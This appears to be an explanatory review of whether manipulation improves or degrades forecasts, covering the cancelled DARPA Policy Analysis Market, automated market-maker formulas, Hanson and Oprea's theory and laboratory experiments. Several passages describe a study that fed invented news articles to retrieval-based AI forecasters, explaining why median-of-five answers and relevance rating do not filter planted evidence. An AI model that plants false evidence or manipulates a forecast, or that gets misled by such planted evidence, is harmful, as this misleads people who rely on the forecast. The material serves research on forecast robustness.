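# Does attempted manipulation improve or degrade forecasts? Evidence from prediction markets and AI forecasters

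## What counts as manipulating a forecast

A manipulator is someone who acts to move a forecast for a reason other than making it accurate. People have a motive to do this because others act on forecasts. Some forecasts come from prediction markets, which trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. The University of Iowa ran one on the 1988 US presidential election, and later markets have covered printer sales, film receipts and the fall of Saddam Hussein. Language models that search the news now make similar forecasts. Some economists argue that manipulators can make a market's forecasts better, not worse as one might expect.

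### The market that never opened

Worry about manipulation reached the newspapers in July 2003, over a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's research arm. Robin Hanson, one of the project's designers, describes the plan in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and US involvement in eight Middle Eastern countries, quarter by quarter. They could also bet on combinations, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

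On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the Policy Analysis Market at a press conference. In a letter they had sent to the Pentagon, quoted in Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD’s Terrorism Futures Market* (2003), they pointed out that DARPA would not know who the traders were. Terrorists could therefore take part, either to profit from their own attacks or to bet against them and mislead American intelligence. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day. In DARPA's press release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), the agency's director listed manipulation by adversaries among the "daunting" problems the programme had faced.

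Manipulation was therefore one of the stated reasons, though probably not the decisive one. In *DARPA and the Futures Market*, a Senate speech on the day of the press conference, Dorgan (2003) called the project wasteful, offensive and stupid but did not mention manipulation. Part of the senators' charge was also wrong. Hanson maintains that the designers never meant to take bets on individual terrorist attacks. But the senators had some basis for the idea, since a Defense Department report to Congress that May had described a contract paying $1 if an attack took place, and the project's own web page showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat as a sample item.

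That same week, the economist Joseph Stiglitz (2003) put the objection more carefully in *Terrorism*. He argued that if trading is anonymous, someone can manipulate the price, particularly where few people trade, and so create false security or false alarm, but that if it is not anonymous, anyone who knows something about terrorism will keep away. Hanson's colleagues had begun laboratory experiments on price manipulation at the start of the project because so many people had raised the concern, but the market was cancelled before it could be tested there. Two decades later, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) cited the affair in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* when explaining why they had placed bets to test the effects of manipulation.

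### How a price becomes a probability

Wyden gave a fair account of how the market works at the press conference (transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003). A contract pays a dollar if some event happens. Someone who buys early might pay 5 cents and stand to gain 95, while someone who buys later, when more people expect the event, might pay 50 cents and stand to gain 50. The winnings come from the traders who turn out to be wrong.

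Suppose a trader thinks the event has a 30% chance of happening and sees the contract on sale for 20 cents. She expects it to pay 30 cents on average, a gain of 10 cents per contract, so she buys, which raises the price. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% sells for the same reason, which lowers the price. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance.

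Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) point out in *Prediction Markets* that a price can be read as a probability only if traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff. An airline might pay 25 cents for a contract on a war that it thinks is only 20% likely, because the contract pays out when the airline is losing money elsewhere. The price then includes an insurance premium. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this distortion is small in most prediction markets because little money is at stake.

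A trader also needs a counterparty, someone who takes the other side of the bet and gains what the trader loses. Small markets often lack one. When Hanson's team let a dozen students trade for real money over a few days, only about a dozen trades took place, which he calls a serious failure. The usual remedy is an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and adjusts it as people buy or sell.

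Rasooly and Rozzi set out the formula behind the markets they studied on Manifold, a large prediction-market site. The market maker holds a stock of "yes" shares and a stock of "no" shares, each of which pays 1 if its side wins. Call the two stocks y and n. The price of a yes share is n/(n + y), so with 100 of each it is 0.50. A trader who spends 10 on yes shares sets off these steps:

1. The market maker turns the 10 into 10 new yes shares and 10 new no shares, and now holds 110 of each.
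2. It hands the trader enough yes shares to bring the product of the two stocks back to its old value, 100 × 100 = 10,000. That leaves it with about 90.9 yes shares, so the trader receives about 19.1.
3. The new price is 110/(110 + 90.9), or about 0.55.

The trader has moved the forecast from 50% to 55%, and the formula would have given the same result whether she was well informed, mistaken or trying to manipulate the forecast. Only another trader can move the price back. The size of the change also depends heavily on how many shares the market maker holds. If it had held 1,000 of each kind, the same trade would have moved the price by only half a percentage point.

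A market maker trades at its quoted price even with better-informed people, so its operator should expect to lose money. The Policy Analysis Market's designers budgeted $50,000 for such losses and therefore limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. That limit addresses the fear that terrorists would finance themselves by trading, but it is less effective against someone who wants to mislead, because that person doesn't need to make money on the bets.

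### How an AI forecaster reaches a number

A retrieval-based AI forecaster is a language-model system that searches for news on a question, reads what it finds and returns a probability. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) built several to attack them with invented news articles. They followed a design by Halawi and colleagues that they consider representative of systems in use.

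One of their questions was whether the football club Nice would win the French league in 2025–26. The language model first writes five search queries. A search program then compares the queries and the question with a store of news articles and returns the twenty closest matches from the sixty days before the forecast. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. In the basic version, it keeps up to ten articles that score at least 4 and condenses them into bullet points. It then reasons through the question and gives a probability five separate times, because a language model's answers vary between runs, and the system reports the median.

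Taking the median of the five attempts protects the forecast against one stray answer, but not against a false article that has reached the bullet points, because all five attempts start from the same summary. The rating step does not help much either, since it measures an article's relevance to the question, not its accuracy.

### Price, evidence, event

The senators' letter and the debate after it ran together several things that a person might do to a forecast.

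Price manipulation is trading to move the price. A terrorist who bets against his own planned attack, so that analysts see a low probability and relax, is manipulating the price. He expects to lose the bet and accepts the loss as the cost of deceiving them.

Planted evidence is false material that someone publishes so that a human or machine forecaster will read it and change the forecast. The person who plants it doesn't have to trade. This is the obvious way to attack an AI forecaster, which has no order book to trade in, but it also works on human traders. A manipulator can combine it with trading by buying contracts, spreading a rumour and selling to those who believe it.

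Settlement manipulation means changing the event that decides which contracts pay, or changing the measurement of that event. Stiglitz made a similar point when he compared the Pentagon's market to fire insurance, because a man who has insured his house for 110% of its value has a reason to burn it down. An easier method is to tamper with the record of the event, such as the instrument reading or official report that the contract names as its source. Traders who predicted the event correctly can then lose money to the trader who altered the record.

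One case that worried the senators falls outside all of these: a terrorist buys contracts on an attack he has already decided to carry out. *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (Dorgan, 2003), a letter to the Washington Post, accused the market of inviting manipulation both by people who wished to mislead and by people who wanted to win their bets. The terrorist wants to win his bet, but his trades push the price towards the truth, so they improve the forecast even though letting him profit would be repugnant. The case is different if he attacks because the contract pays.

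These attacks overlap somewhat. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that AI forecasters can find human forecasts, including market prices, in their search results. Someone who manipulates a market price may therefore also be giving AI forecasters misleading evidence.

### Four questions that studies merge

The question "Can people manipulate prediction markets?" has at least four meanings, and the answer can be yes for one and no for another, even within a single study.

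It is hard to tell whether attempted manipulation moved a forecast, because forecasts also move without it. A price that rises after a suspicious purchase might have risen anyway, which makes historical cases hard to judge. Rasooly and Rozzi addressed this by randomly choosing whether to bet yes, bet no or not bet in each of 817 markets. The markets they left alone showed how prices would have behaved without their bets. Tests of AI forecasters need a similar comparison, because their forecasts also vary between runs. When Lu and Zhang ran one of their forecasters twice on the same questions, changing only the random seed, the two forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% appeared to switch sides of the 50% line.

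Attempts at manipulation differ in how long they move a forecast. A price that jumps at noon and returns to its earlier level by one o'clock misleads only people who check it in between. The share of a price shock that later trading undoes is called the reversion, and it depends on other traders noticing the error and having enough incentive to correct it. An AI forecaster has no price for traders to correct. It computes a new answer each time, so the effect of a planted article should last as long as searches keep finding the article, which could be sixty days in Lu and Zhang's set-up.

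Does accuracy fall? The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores as follows:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

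The score on a single question is almost no evidence of whether manipulation improved or degraded a forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a manipulator pushes the forecast from 0.6 to 0.8. If the event happens, the manipulated forecast scores 0.04 and the honest one would have scored 0.16 (lower is better), so the manipulator appears to have helped. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36. On average, the manipulated forecast scores 0.28 and the honest one 0.24, so manipulation does make the forecast worse, but this difference is small compared with the effect of chance on any one question. With these figures, it takes about a hundred independent questions before the average difference is two standard errors from zero.

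It matters whether the questions are independent. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster that treats an election as a coin toss, picks a winner and answers every later political question as if that candidate had won. Half the time, it will appear to be an excellent forecaster. A hundred questions that all depend on one election therefore provide much less evidence of skill than a hundred independent questions.

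The average also needs to be compared with the same forecaster's score on the same questions when nobody interferes. Otherwise, a poor score under attack may only show that the forecaster was already poor. The undisturbed run must also be free of leaked answers. Researchers often test AI forecasters on past events, and Paleka and colleagues found that search engines set to return only old pages let through later information. If that information reveals the answer during the undisturbed run, an attack will seem to reduce accuracy that the system never had.

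A manipulator can clearly move forecasts in the intended direction without making them less accurate. In one of Lu and Zhang's tests, false articles pushed forecasts towards "no" by about 0.08 on average, and the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177. Without the articles, the forecaster had given the events an average chance of 39%, but only 15% of them happened, so the push towards "no" was in the right direction. Five balanced articles per question, written with no intent to deceive, worsened the same forecaster's score to 0.227. Some of the apparent effect of false articles can therefore come from the extra reading, which a careful experiment measures separately.

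One test of whether manipulation degrades a forecast is whether the people who rely on it make worse decisions. Accuracy is a weak guide to this. Suppose the true chance of an attack on a port is 5%, the authorities send guards whenever the forecast is above 3%, and a manipulator lowers the forecast to 1%. The expected Brier score worsens by 0.0016, which hardly any study could detect, but no guards are sent. If the true chance were 60% and the manipulator raised the forecast to 80%, the score would worsen far more, but the guards would be sent either way. Dorgan thought no responsible official would base life-and-death decisions on market prices. If he was right, a manipulated price would do little harm through officials' decisions. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) studied in the laboratory whether manipulation worsens decisions.

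Accuracy and usefulness can conflict. If a high price leads the authorities to send guards who stop an attack, the forecast was useful but gets a poor Brier score. When DARPA's director cancelled the programme, he raised a related problem in addition to manipulation: whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the market to prevent attacks.

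## Why a manipulator can make a market more accurate

A person who trades to mislead others expects to lose money, and the traders on the other side expect to gain it. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea built a formal model of how this affects the price. The draft they circulated in March 2004, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, said that a certain kind of manipulation increases accuracy. The published article, *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), said only that it can increase accuracy.

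### A trader with a secret target

Hanson and Oprea started from the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model of how stock prices absorb private information. Kyle's market has informed traders, who know something about the contract's value, and noise traders, who are hedging, gambling or mistaken, so their orders carry no information. Market makers set the price. They see only the total of everyone's orders, so they can't tell who is buying. They raise the price when there is more buying than selling, because some of the buyers may be informed.

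Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator to this market. He values profit as the other traders do, but he also wants the price to be close to a target. His dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from that target, so missing it by 10 points is four times as bad for him as missing it by 5. The other traders know that he may be present. They don't know his target, but they have beliefs about its average and how widely it might vary.

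In this model the average target has no effect on prices. Suppose the market makers know from experience that a candidate's supporters buy about 500 more shares than the facts justify. They subtract 500 from the total bought before drawing any conclusion from it. If the supporters buy their usual 500 extra shares, the price ends up where it would have been in a market without them. If they don't, the market makers mistake the shortfall for bad news about the candidate, and the price falls.

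Uncertainty about the manipulator's target can make the market more accurate. Market makers can't subtract the part of the manipulator's trading that they can't predict, so it adds noise to the total orders they see. They therefore learn less from each order and move the price less in response. An informed trader can then buy more before the price rises. She earns more from her information, so other people find it worth paying for the same information.

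A manipulator subsidizes a prediction market at his own expense, and economists already had reasons to want such subsidies. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) explain in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* that a market fails if it contains only rational people trading for profit, since anyone who receives an offer has to ask what the other side knows. They think most prediction markets have trouble attracting enough uninformed traders, and they discuss sports betting and outright subsidies as ways to bring them in.

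### What more noise does to accuracy

Kyle's original model is simple enough to illustrate the mechanism with numbers. The calculation below treats the manipulator's trades only as noise, so it leaves out how he decides how hard to try to move the price.

Suppose N traders each pay to learn exactly what a contract is worth. Let S be the variance of that worth as everyone else sees it before trading starts, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise traders' combined order, measured in shares. If the informed traders are risk-neutral and each trades as profitably as she can, two formulas follow:

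- Each informed trader expects to gain s√S / ((N + 1)√N).
- The variance that remains after trading is S / (N + 1).

The amount of noise appears in the first formula but not in the second. If the number of informed traders stays the same, doubling the noise does not change the price's accuracy, because each informed trader also doubles her orders. The price becomes more accurate only if the higher gains bring in another informed trader.

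Suppose outsiders can estimate a contract's value with a standard error, √S, of $0.20, and learning the true value costs $45. People will pay for the information as long as they expect to gain at least $45 from trading on it.

| Noise (shares) | Informed traders | Gain to each, before the $45 | Gain to each if one more joined | Standard error of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | $47 | $29 | 11.5 points |
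| 2,000 | 3 | $58 | $40 | 10 points |

The extra noise makes room for a third informed trader, and the third trader makes the price more accurate.

Most of the informed traders' profit comes from the manipulator. Suppose the ordinary noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, and his unpredictable buying and selling raises the standard deviation of the combined orders to 2,000. (Variances add, so his own orders have a standard deviation of about 1,730 shares.) The informed traders now gain $173 between them, $130 of it from him. The ordinary noise traders lose $43, down from $94 before he arrived, because the market makers now respond less to each order. An order for 1,000 shares now moves the price by 4.3 points instead of 9.4.

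The improvement is modest, though, and it comes in steps. The manipulator could increase the noise by half, to 1,500 shares, without changing accuracy, because that would still support only two informed traders. Each further gain requires more noise than the last, and cutting the standard error from 10 points to 5 would take fifteen informed traders and about 14,000 shares of noise. If the contract's worth is the probability of an event, going from two informed traders to three improves the expected Brier score by only 0.003, which only a very large study could detect.

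In his chapter on foul play in *Information Markets* (2006), edited by Hahn and Tetlock, Hanson cites some field evidence that markets with more noise trading, and so more volume, tend to be more accurate, other things being equal. This fits the theory, but it is hard to separate the effect of volume from other causes of accuracy. For example, people bet heavily on presidential elections, but pollsters and journalists also produce far more public information about them than about most other questions.

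### Where the manipulator's money goes

The market makers in Kyle's model consider what an order might mean, whereas an automated market maker applies a formula. That formula makes it easy to trace who gains and who loses money.

Hanson invented one such formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Suppose the market maker has sold Y yes shares and Z no shares, each of which pays $1 if its side wins. The price of a yes share is then

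e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(Z/b))

and a trader pays whatever her purchase adds to the quantity b · ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(Z/b)). The operator chooses b. The larger it is, the more shares a trader has to buy to move the price by a given amount.

Suppose b is $1,000, the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 50%. A manipulator who wants to push the price to 75 cents has to buy 1,099 yes shares for $693. They are worth $549 on average, so he expects to lose $144. Someone who knows the true probability can then bring the price back to 50 cents by buying 1,099 no shares for $405. Her shares are also worth $549 on average, so she expects to gain $144. The operator breaks even, because it collects about $1,099 from the two traders and owes $1,099 whichever side wins.

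In general, a manipulator who moves the price from the true probability p to some other number q expects to lose b · KL(p||q), where

KL(p||q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly q approximates p. A trader who moves the price back expects to gain the same amount.

If nobody moves the price back, the manipulator still expects to lose his $144, but the money goes to the operator and the price stays wrong. His loss helps accuracy only if it goes to someone who corrects the price. Even then, in this example, the correction only returns the forecast to the 50% it started from. The forecast ends up better than it started only if the prospect of winning such bets leads someone to learn something new, as it does in Kyle's model.

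Traders earn very little by correcting small pushes. Moving the price from 50 to 55 cents costs the manipulator $5, compared with $144 for moving it to 75 cents. A trader who had to pay $45 to learn the true probability would lose money by correcting any push of less than about 15 points. The reward is also small in thin markets. With b at $100, moving the price from 50 to 75 cents costs the manipulator only $14, and a share of that is too little to motivate much research.

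A manipulator who wants to keep the price at 75 cents has to pay again each time someone corrects it, so five corrections would cost him about $719 in expected losses. *prediction market manipulation* (2010), a post on the blog Offsetting Behaviour, says he can only rent the price signal, not buy it. But if no other traders are watching the market, he pays once and the false price lasts until the contract settles.

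### A surprise attack and an expected one

A manipulator's trade does move the price. The journalist Matthew Yglesias worried that coal and oil companies might gladly lose money in a betting market on climate change if a misleading price weakened support for clean-energy laws. In a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson replied that rich manipulators would be good for the market, and he suggested that people think this is impossible because they confuse two questions.

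Economists distinguish two effects of manipulation. The ex post effect is what a particular trade does to the price when everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. Hanson agrees that this effect moves the price in the direction the manipulator wants: the more he buys, the higher the price. The ex ante effect is what happens on average once everybody knows that manipulators may be present, but before anyone knows which way they will push or how hard. Other traders expect to win their bets against manipulators, so they trade more and do more research.

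In the Kyle example, manipulation makes the price much less accurate when nobody expects it. Suppose two informed traders and the market makers expect noise of 1,000 shares, but a manipulator raises it to 2,000. The market makers respond too strongly to his orders, and the informed traders, who chose their orders expecting less noise, don't trade enough to offset him. The standard error of the price rises from 11.5 points to 20, no better than the outsiders' estimate before trading began. Once everyone expects the extra noise, the standard error returns to 11.5 with the same two informed traders and falls to 10 if a third joins.

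So Hanson and Yglesias can both be right, at different times. A market that has never seen a manipulator may be badly wrong on the day the first one arrives, which could be the day its forecast matters. The theory describes a market where traders have already adjusted, and it doesn't cover how long the adjustment takes.

A reader of Hanson's post asked how a market can ignore a manipulator yet respond to an insider whose information no research could uncover, when nobody can tell the two apart. In Kyle's model, the price responds to both by the same amount per share. The market makers set that amount according to how often such orders have come from informed traders. Any particular price may therefore be too high because a manipulator has been buying, or too low because the market makers mistook an insider for a manipulator.

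### What the argument needs

Hanson concedes that the theory relies on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. At least four things must be true before we can expect a manipulator to make a market more accurate.

- *Other traders are right about the manipulator's bias on average.* They don't need to know what he wants today, but they do need to know what people like him usually want. If they think he is as likely to push down as up, and he always pushes up, the price will be too high until they learn better.
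- *Informed traders have enough capital to bet against him.* In their model Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume cautious traders, for whom an extra dollar matters less the more money they have (logarithmic utility). A trader that cautious with $1,000 to her name, who knew that the true probability was 50%, would bring the price in the last example down from 75 cents only to about 63. With $10,000 she would bring it to between 52 and 53. Hanson points out that many traders with a little money can do the work of a few with a lot, and he lists a market where everyone is very averse to risk as one of his exceptions.
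- *People can buy the information.* Wolfers and Zitzewitz say that manipulation becomes more expensive when anyone may enter the market and has some means of becoming informed. A company that wants to keep its forecasts secret will not let just anyone in, and the information may cost more than a trader can earn from it. Sometimes it isn't for sale at any price. If the manipulator is a terrorist betting on his own plans, he may be the only person who has it.
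- *The contract settles honestly.* If the manipulator can falsify the result, the trader who corrected the price in the example above loses her $405, and next time she will leave the false price alone.

The market also needs traders who only want to profit from their bets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz imagine an industry that uses a prediction market to choose a technical standard, with only the industry's own firms trading. Each firm has more at stake in the choice than in its bets, so it trades to get the standard it prefers. The market then becomes an auction, or a vote if each firm's trading is capped. Wolfers and Zitzewitz would rather hold the auction openly than run it through a prediction market.

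Presidential election markets meet these conditions better than the Policy Analysis Market would have. An election attracts many traders with capital, they can buy plenty of research, and the official count is hard to falsify. The Policy Analysis Market would have had small bets, the best information on its subject was secret, and few traders knew the habits of its possible manipulators. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect that manipulation would have made that market more accurate.

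### Accuracy isn't everything

Hanson and Oprea's argument reached a wider audience after the price of a contract on Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 presidential election jumped and then fell back on the Irish exchange Intrade. Some observers suspected manipulation. In a post titled *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend*, the economist Michael Giberson repeated Hanson and Oprea's point that manipulators subsidise informed traders and give them a reason to collect more information.

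But Giberson also noted that even someone with full access to the trading records would struggle to distinguish a rich manipulator from a rich trader with an unusual opinion. Any price may therefore reflect an attempt to mislead, and he thought this possibility made prices less trustworthy as predictors.

Eric Zitzewitz, co-author of *Five Open Questions*, wrote a reply titled "Is Manipulation Good for a Prediction Market? Accuracy Isn't Everything," according to Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation*. It is hard to dispute that accuracy isn't everything, since Hanson's model is about average error and some errors do far more harm than others.

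Hanson makes a version of this point himself in the Hahn and Tetlock volume. He supposes that terrorists can make a market's errors coincide with their biggest attacks. In his example, nine planned attacks would each do $1 million of damage and a tenth would do $100 million. Without manipulators, the market fails to warn of two attacks, chosen at random, which would do about $22 million of damage on average. Manipulators then arrive, informed traders profit from them and do more research, and the market misses only one attack, but the terrorists have made sure it is the $100 million one. The damage from missed attacks therefore rises from an expected $22 million to $100 million, even though the market misses half as many.

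Hanson's remedy is to have people bet on the amount of harm instead of on whether an attack happens, so that the biggest attacks affect the price most. This would probably help, but measuring harm and writing a contract on it is harder than recording whether an attack took place.

Measures of accuracy also leave out whether people trust the forecast. A manager who doubts a good forecast may do no better than one who believes a bad forecast. In the experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, suspicion of manipulation alone led managers to choose worse policies. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism works only if traders expect manipulators, and managers are likely to expect them too.

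### When the manipulator makes money

So far the manipulator has always expected to lose money, but manipulation can also be profitable. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale showed in 1992 that someone with no information can profit by buying a stock and then selling it, provided other investors think he may be buying because he knows something.

The same thing can happen in the market with b at $1,000. The manipulator pays $693 to raise the price from 50 to 75 cents. Other traders conclude that he knows something and buy 1,099 shares, which takes the price to 90 cents. He then sells all his shares back to the market maker for $916. He makes $223 whatever the outcome, and the price settles at 75 cents although the true probability is still 50%. His followers pay $916 for shares worth $549 on average.

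If nobody had followed him, he would have broken even, because under this formula, a trader who reverses a trade before anyone else trades gets all his money back. All of his profit comes from people who mistook him for an informed trader. If enough traders know the true probability, they will sell to him at 75 cents and he will lose. The outcome depends on how many people in the market treat its price as evidence.

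Informed traders can also manipulate the price. Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on them to push it towards the truth, but *Informed Manipulation* shows that insiders may have an incentive to trade in the wrong direction first, accepting short-term losses so that they can later trade on what they know at better prices. Until they do, they are deliberately making the price a worse forecast.

Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi described another way to profit in 1992. Many futures contracts pay according to the price of an asset on the final day. A trader can buy futures and then buy the asset to push up its price, losing money on the asset but making more on the futures. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that traders have manipulated the settlement prices of stock-index and municipal-bond futures. The scheme would not work in an ordinary prediction market, because its contracts pay according to the outcome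 of an event. It could work if someone issued another contract that paid according to the prediction market's price.

### Traders who learn from the price

Treating the price as evidence is often sensible. A trader who thinks an event has a 30% chance and sees a price of 60 cents should wonder what she has missed. If she raises her estimate to 50%, she will bet less against the price than she would have at 30%, so if a manipulator pushed the price up, part of the increase will remain. Rasooly and Rozzi built a model of this to explain what happened to prices after their bets on Manifold.

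The damage may be worse when the manipulator has information the market needs. Chen, Gao and colleagues analysed markets in which one trader may have an outside reason to move the price, and the others don't know whether she does. They found that if that reason is strong enough, the others can no longer trust her trades. For example, a trader who has seen either good or bad news about a project would normally buy on good news and sell on bad, so the next trader could infer what she saw from her trade. But if she may also be earning a bonus for a high price, she might buy in both cases. The next trader then learns less from her purchase, even if she was honest.

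This result is in tension with Hanson and Oprea's because the models differ in who holds the information. In Hanson and Oprea's model, as in Kyle's, traders can pay for more information, and the manipulator's losses help cover the cost. In Chen and colleagues' model, one trader already has information that the others hope to learn from her trades, and they can't use profits made elsewhere to replace it. A market on a company's own project could easily be like this, with the people who know most about the deadline also having the most to gain from an optimistic forecast.

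Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a manipulator who wants the highest possible price, whatever it costs him. They used a single round of trading and a market scoring rule, the family of formulas that includes Hanson's logarithmic rule. The manipulator imitates traders who have received one of the most favourable pieces of news, and varies which of them he imitates, because everyone would see through him if he simply bought as much as he could. This makes honest traders who do have very good news look suspicious.

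Huang and Shoham propose capping how far the price can move at one time. A cap makes it harder for the manipulator to pass off a huge purchase as excellent news, but it also restricts honest traders who have excellent news and traders who want to reverse a large price move at once.

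## Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets an asset's value, gives traders clues to it and pays some of them to distort the price. The experimenter can then measure how far each price was from that value and compare markets with and without manipulators, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory.

These experiments test only part of the theory. Hanson and Oprea expect manipulators to improve accuracy because they make it more profitable to become informed. But in the experiments that pay people to manipulate, traders get their clues free and can't buy more. So the experiments can show whether traders offset a manipulator, but not whether the chance to profit from one leads traders to gather more information.

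### A bonus for high prices

*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006), reports an experiment with 96 students, who traded in eight sessions of 12. The asset they traded was worth 0, 40 or 100. Before trading began, half the students learned that one of the two wrong values was ruled out, and the other half learned that the other was, so their combined information identified the true value.

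Suppose the asset is worth 40, and that values of 0, 40 and 100 were equally likely at the start. Students who have ruled out 0 expect it to be worth 70 on average, while students who have ruled out 100 expect 20. If they all rely only on their own clues, the first group buys from the second and the price moves towards 70. The price falls to 40 only if the buyers notice that the sellers will accept as little as 30. Someone who had ruled out 40 would value the asset at 50 and refuse that price, so the sellers must have ruled out 100, and the buyers can infer that the asset is worth 40.

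In the manipulation sessions, half the students also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew the direction of this incentive. Students with a bonus bid more, and the others compensated by accepting lower prices (a median of 55, against 60.9).

The manipulators had no detectable effect on accuracy. Squared price error was an estimated 88.95 lower with manipulators, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in four (p = 0.739). That p-value implies a standard error of roughly 270, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 610 to an increase of about 430. Always guessing 47, the average of the three possible values, would give a mean squared error of about 1,690 if each value came up equally often. A fairly serious loss of accuracy could therefore have gone undetected, and the result is not evidence that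 manipulation improved prices.

Prices also tracked the asset's value poorly in both kinds of session, so they contained little information for a manipulator to distort.

### Observers who can't trade

A manipulator usually wants to mislead the people who read the price, who may not be traders themselves. Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added such observers to a laboratory market. As Deck and colleagues describe it, the asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a clue that was right two times in three. Observers watched the market and earned a fixed sum if they guessed the value correctly. The manipulators shared a target value, and each earned a bonus that grew with the percentage of observers who guessed that target.

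Prices combined the traders' clues only partially, but they still helped observers guess better. The manipulators tried to move prices, yet Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that observers became less accurate.

The manipulators' incentives may explain some of this. Each bore their own trading losses, but all of them benefited when an observer guessed the target, so each had a reason to let the others do the expensive trading. Their target was also unrelated to the asset's true value. If both values were equally likely, the target would have matched the true value half the time, so even manipulators who controlled every guess could only have reduced the observers' accuracy to that of a coin toss.

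### A manipulator who knows the answer

Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulator. Eight traders exchanged shares that paid 100 if an event was "black" and 0 if it was "white", with equal chances of each. As in the earlier experiment, each trader's clue was right two times in three. If n of the eight clues point to black, a market that combined them perfectly would reach a price of

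100 / (1 + 4^(4 − n))

so five clues for black give a price of 80 and six give a price of 94.

Forecasters watched the trading and divided 100 units between black and white. The surer they were of an event, the more the payoffs encouraged them to put on it, so the split showed how strongly they believed their forecasts.

One manipulator joined the market in 16 of the 20 rounds. He knew the true outcome and had 1,200 units to trade with, four times as much as an ordinary trader and a third of all the money in the market. His trading profits and losses didn't affect his pay. He earned $12.50 in a round if the forecasters put everything on the wrong event, and $6.25 if they put half on it. The other participants knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

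This manipulation nearly eliminated the correlation between the average price in a round and the price that perfect use of the clues would have produced. The correlation was 0.69 in the session without manipulators and 0.02 in the session with them. Because the manipulators brought extra money into the market, Deck and colleagues also ran a session in which ordinary traders had more cash and nobody manipulated. The correlation there was 0.59, which suggests that the extra money alone did not cause the drop to 0.02.

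Forecasters with no previous experience did worse than guessing, because they tended to favor the event that didn't happen (their forecasts had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth). Those who had been forecasters or traders in an earlier session didn't do this, but their forecasts had no significant relation to the truth.

The price was not very informative even without manipulators, though. Students overpaid for shares that turned out to be worthless, and the average price was only about 10 points higher when the share was worth 100 than when it was worth nothing:

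| | Share worth 0 | Share worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, no manipulator | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| Average price, manipulator present | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| Bids minus asks, no manipulator | −1.9 | +1.8 |
| Bids minus asks, manipulator present | −4.0 | −1.9 |

The last two rows concern orders that nobody has yet accepted. A bid is an offer to buy at a stated price, and an ask is an offer to sell. A trade takes place when somebody accepts either one. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and asks, because they often accepted other people's offers. In one round, a manipulator took part in 82% of the trades and kept the price almost flat without placing a single ask. Most of the waiting orders in that round still came from traders acting on their clues.

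The balance of bids and asks therefore still differed with the share's value, but prices no longer differed significantly. In the manipulation session, the five forecasters who earned most followed this balance and did not respond significantly to prices, while the five who earned least followed prices and interpreted the balance backwards.

Relying on this signal elsewhere would be risky. With a manipulator present, asks outnumbered bids on average even when the share was worth 100, so an observer who took more asks than bids to mean "white" would sometimes have been wrong. The comparison also rests on eight rounds of each kind (p = 0.043). A manipulator who knew that people were watching the waiting orders could add some of his own, since a bid well below the current price costs him nothing unless someone accepts it. Deck and colleagues leave open whether a more sophisticated manipulator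 could exploit this.

The manipulators made money in almost 70% of their rounds, and the ordinary traders lost 9% of their starting cash on average. That is a transfer of about 216 units a round from the traders to the manipulator, whereas in Hanson and Oprea's model the manipulator subsidizes the traders. But these manipulators knew the outcome before anyone else, so they could profit by trading at prices they knew to be wrong, even if they spent some of the round pushing prices the wrong way.

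A more serious weakness is that Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind. All the manipulated rounds involved the same eight traders and four manipulators, so another group might have resisted better. The experiment shows that manipulators can destroy the information in a price but gives little idea of how often they would.

### A robot that buys first and sells later

Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz tested the tactic that Allen and Gale described, in which someone with no information buys and then sells. Their manipulator was a computer program that bought ten shares early in each round and sold them later, whatever the price.

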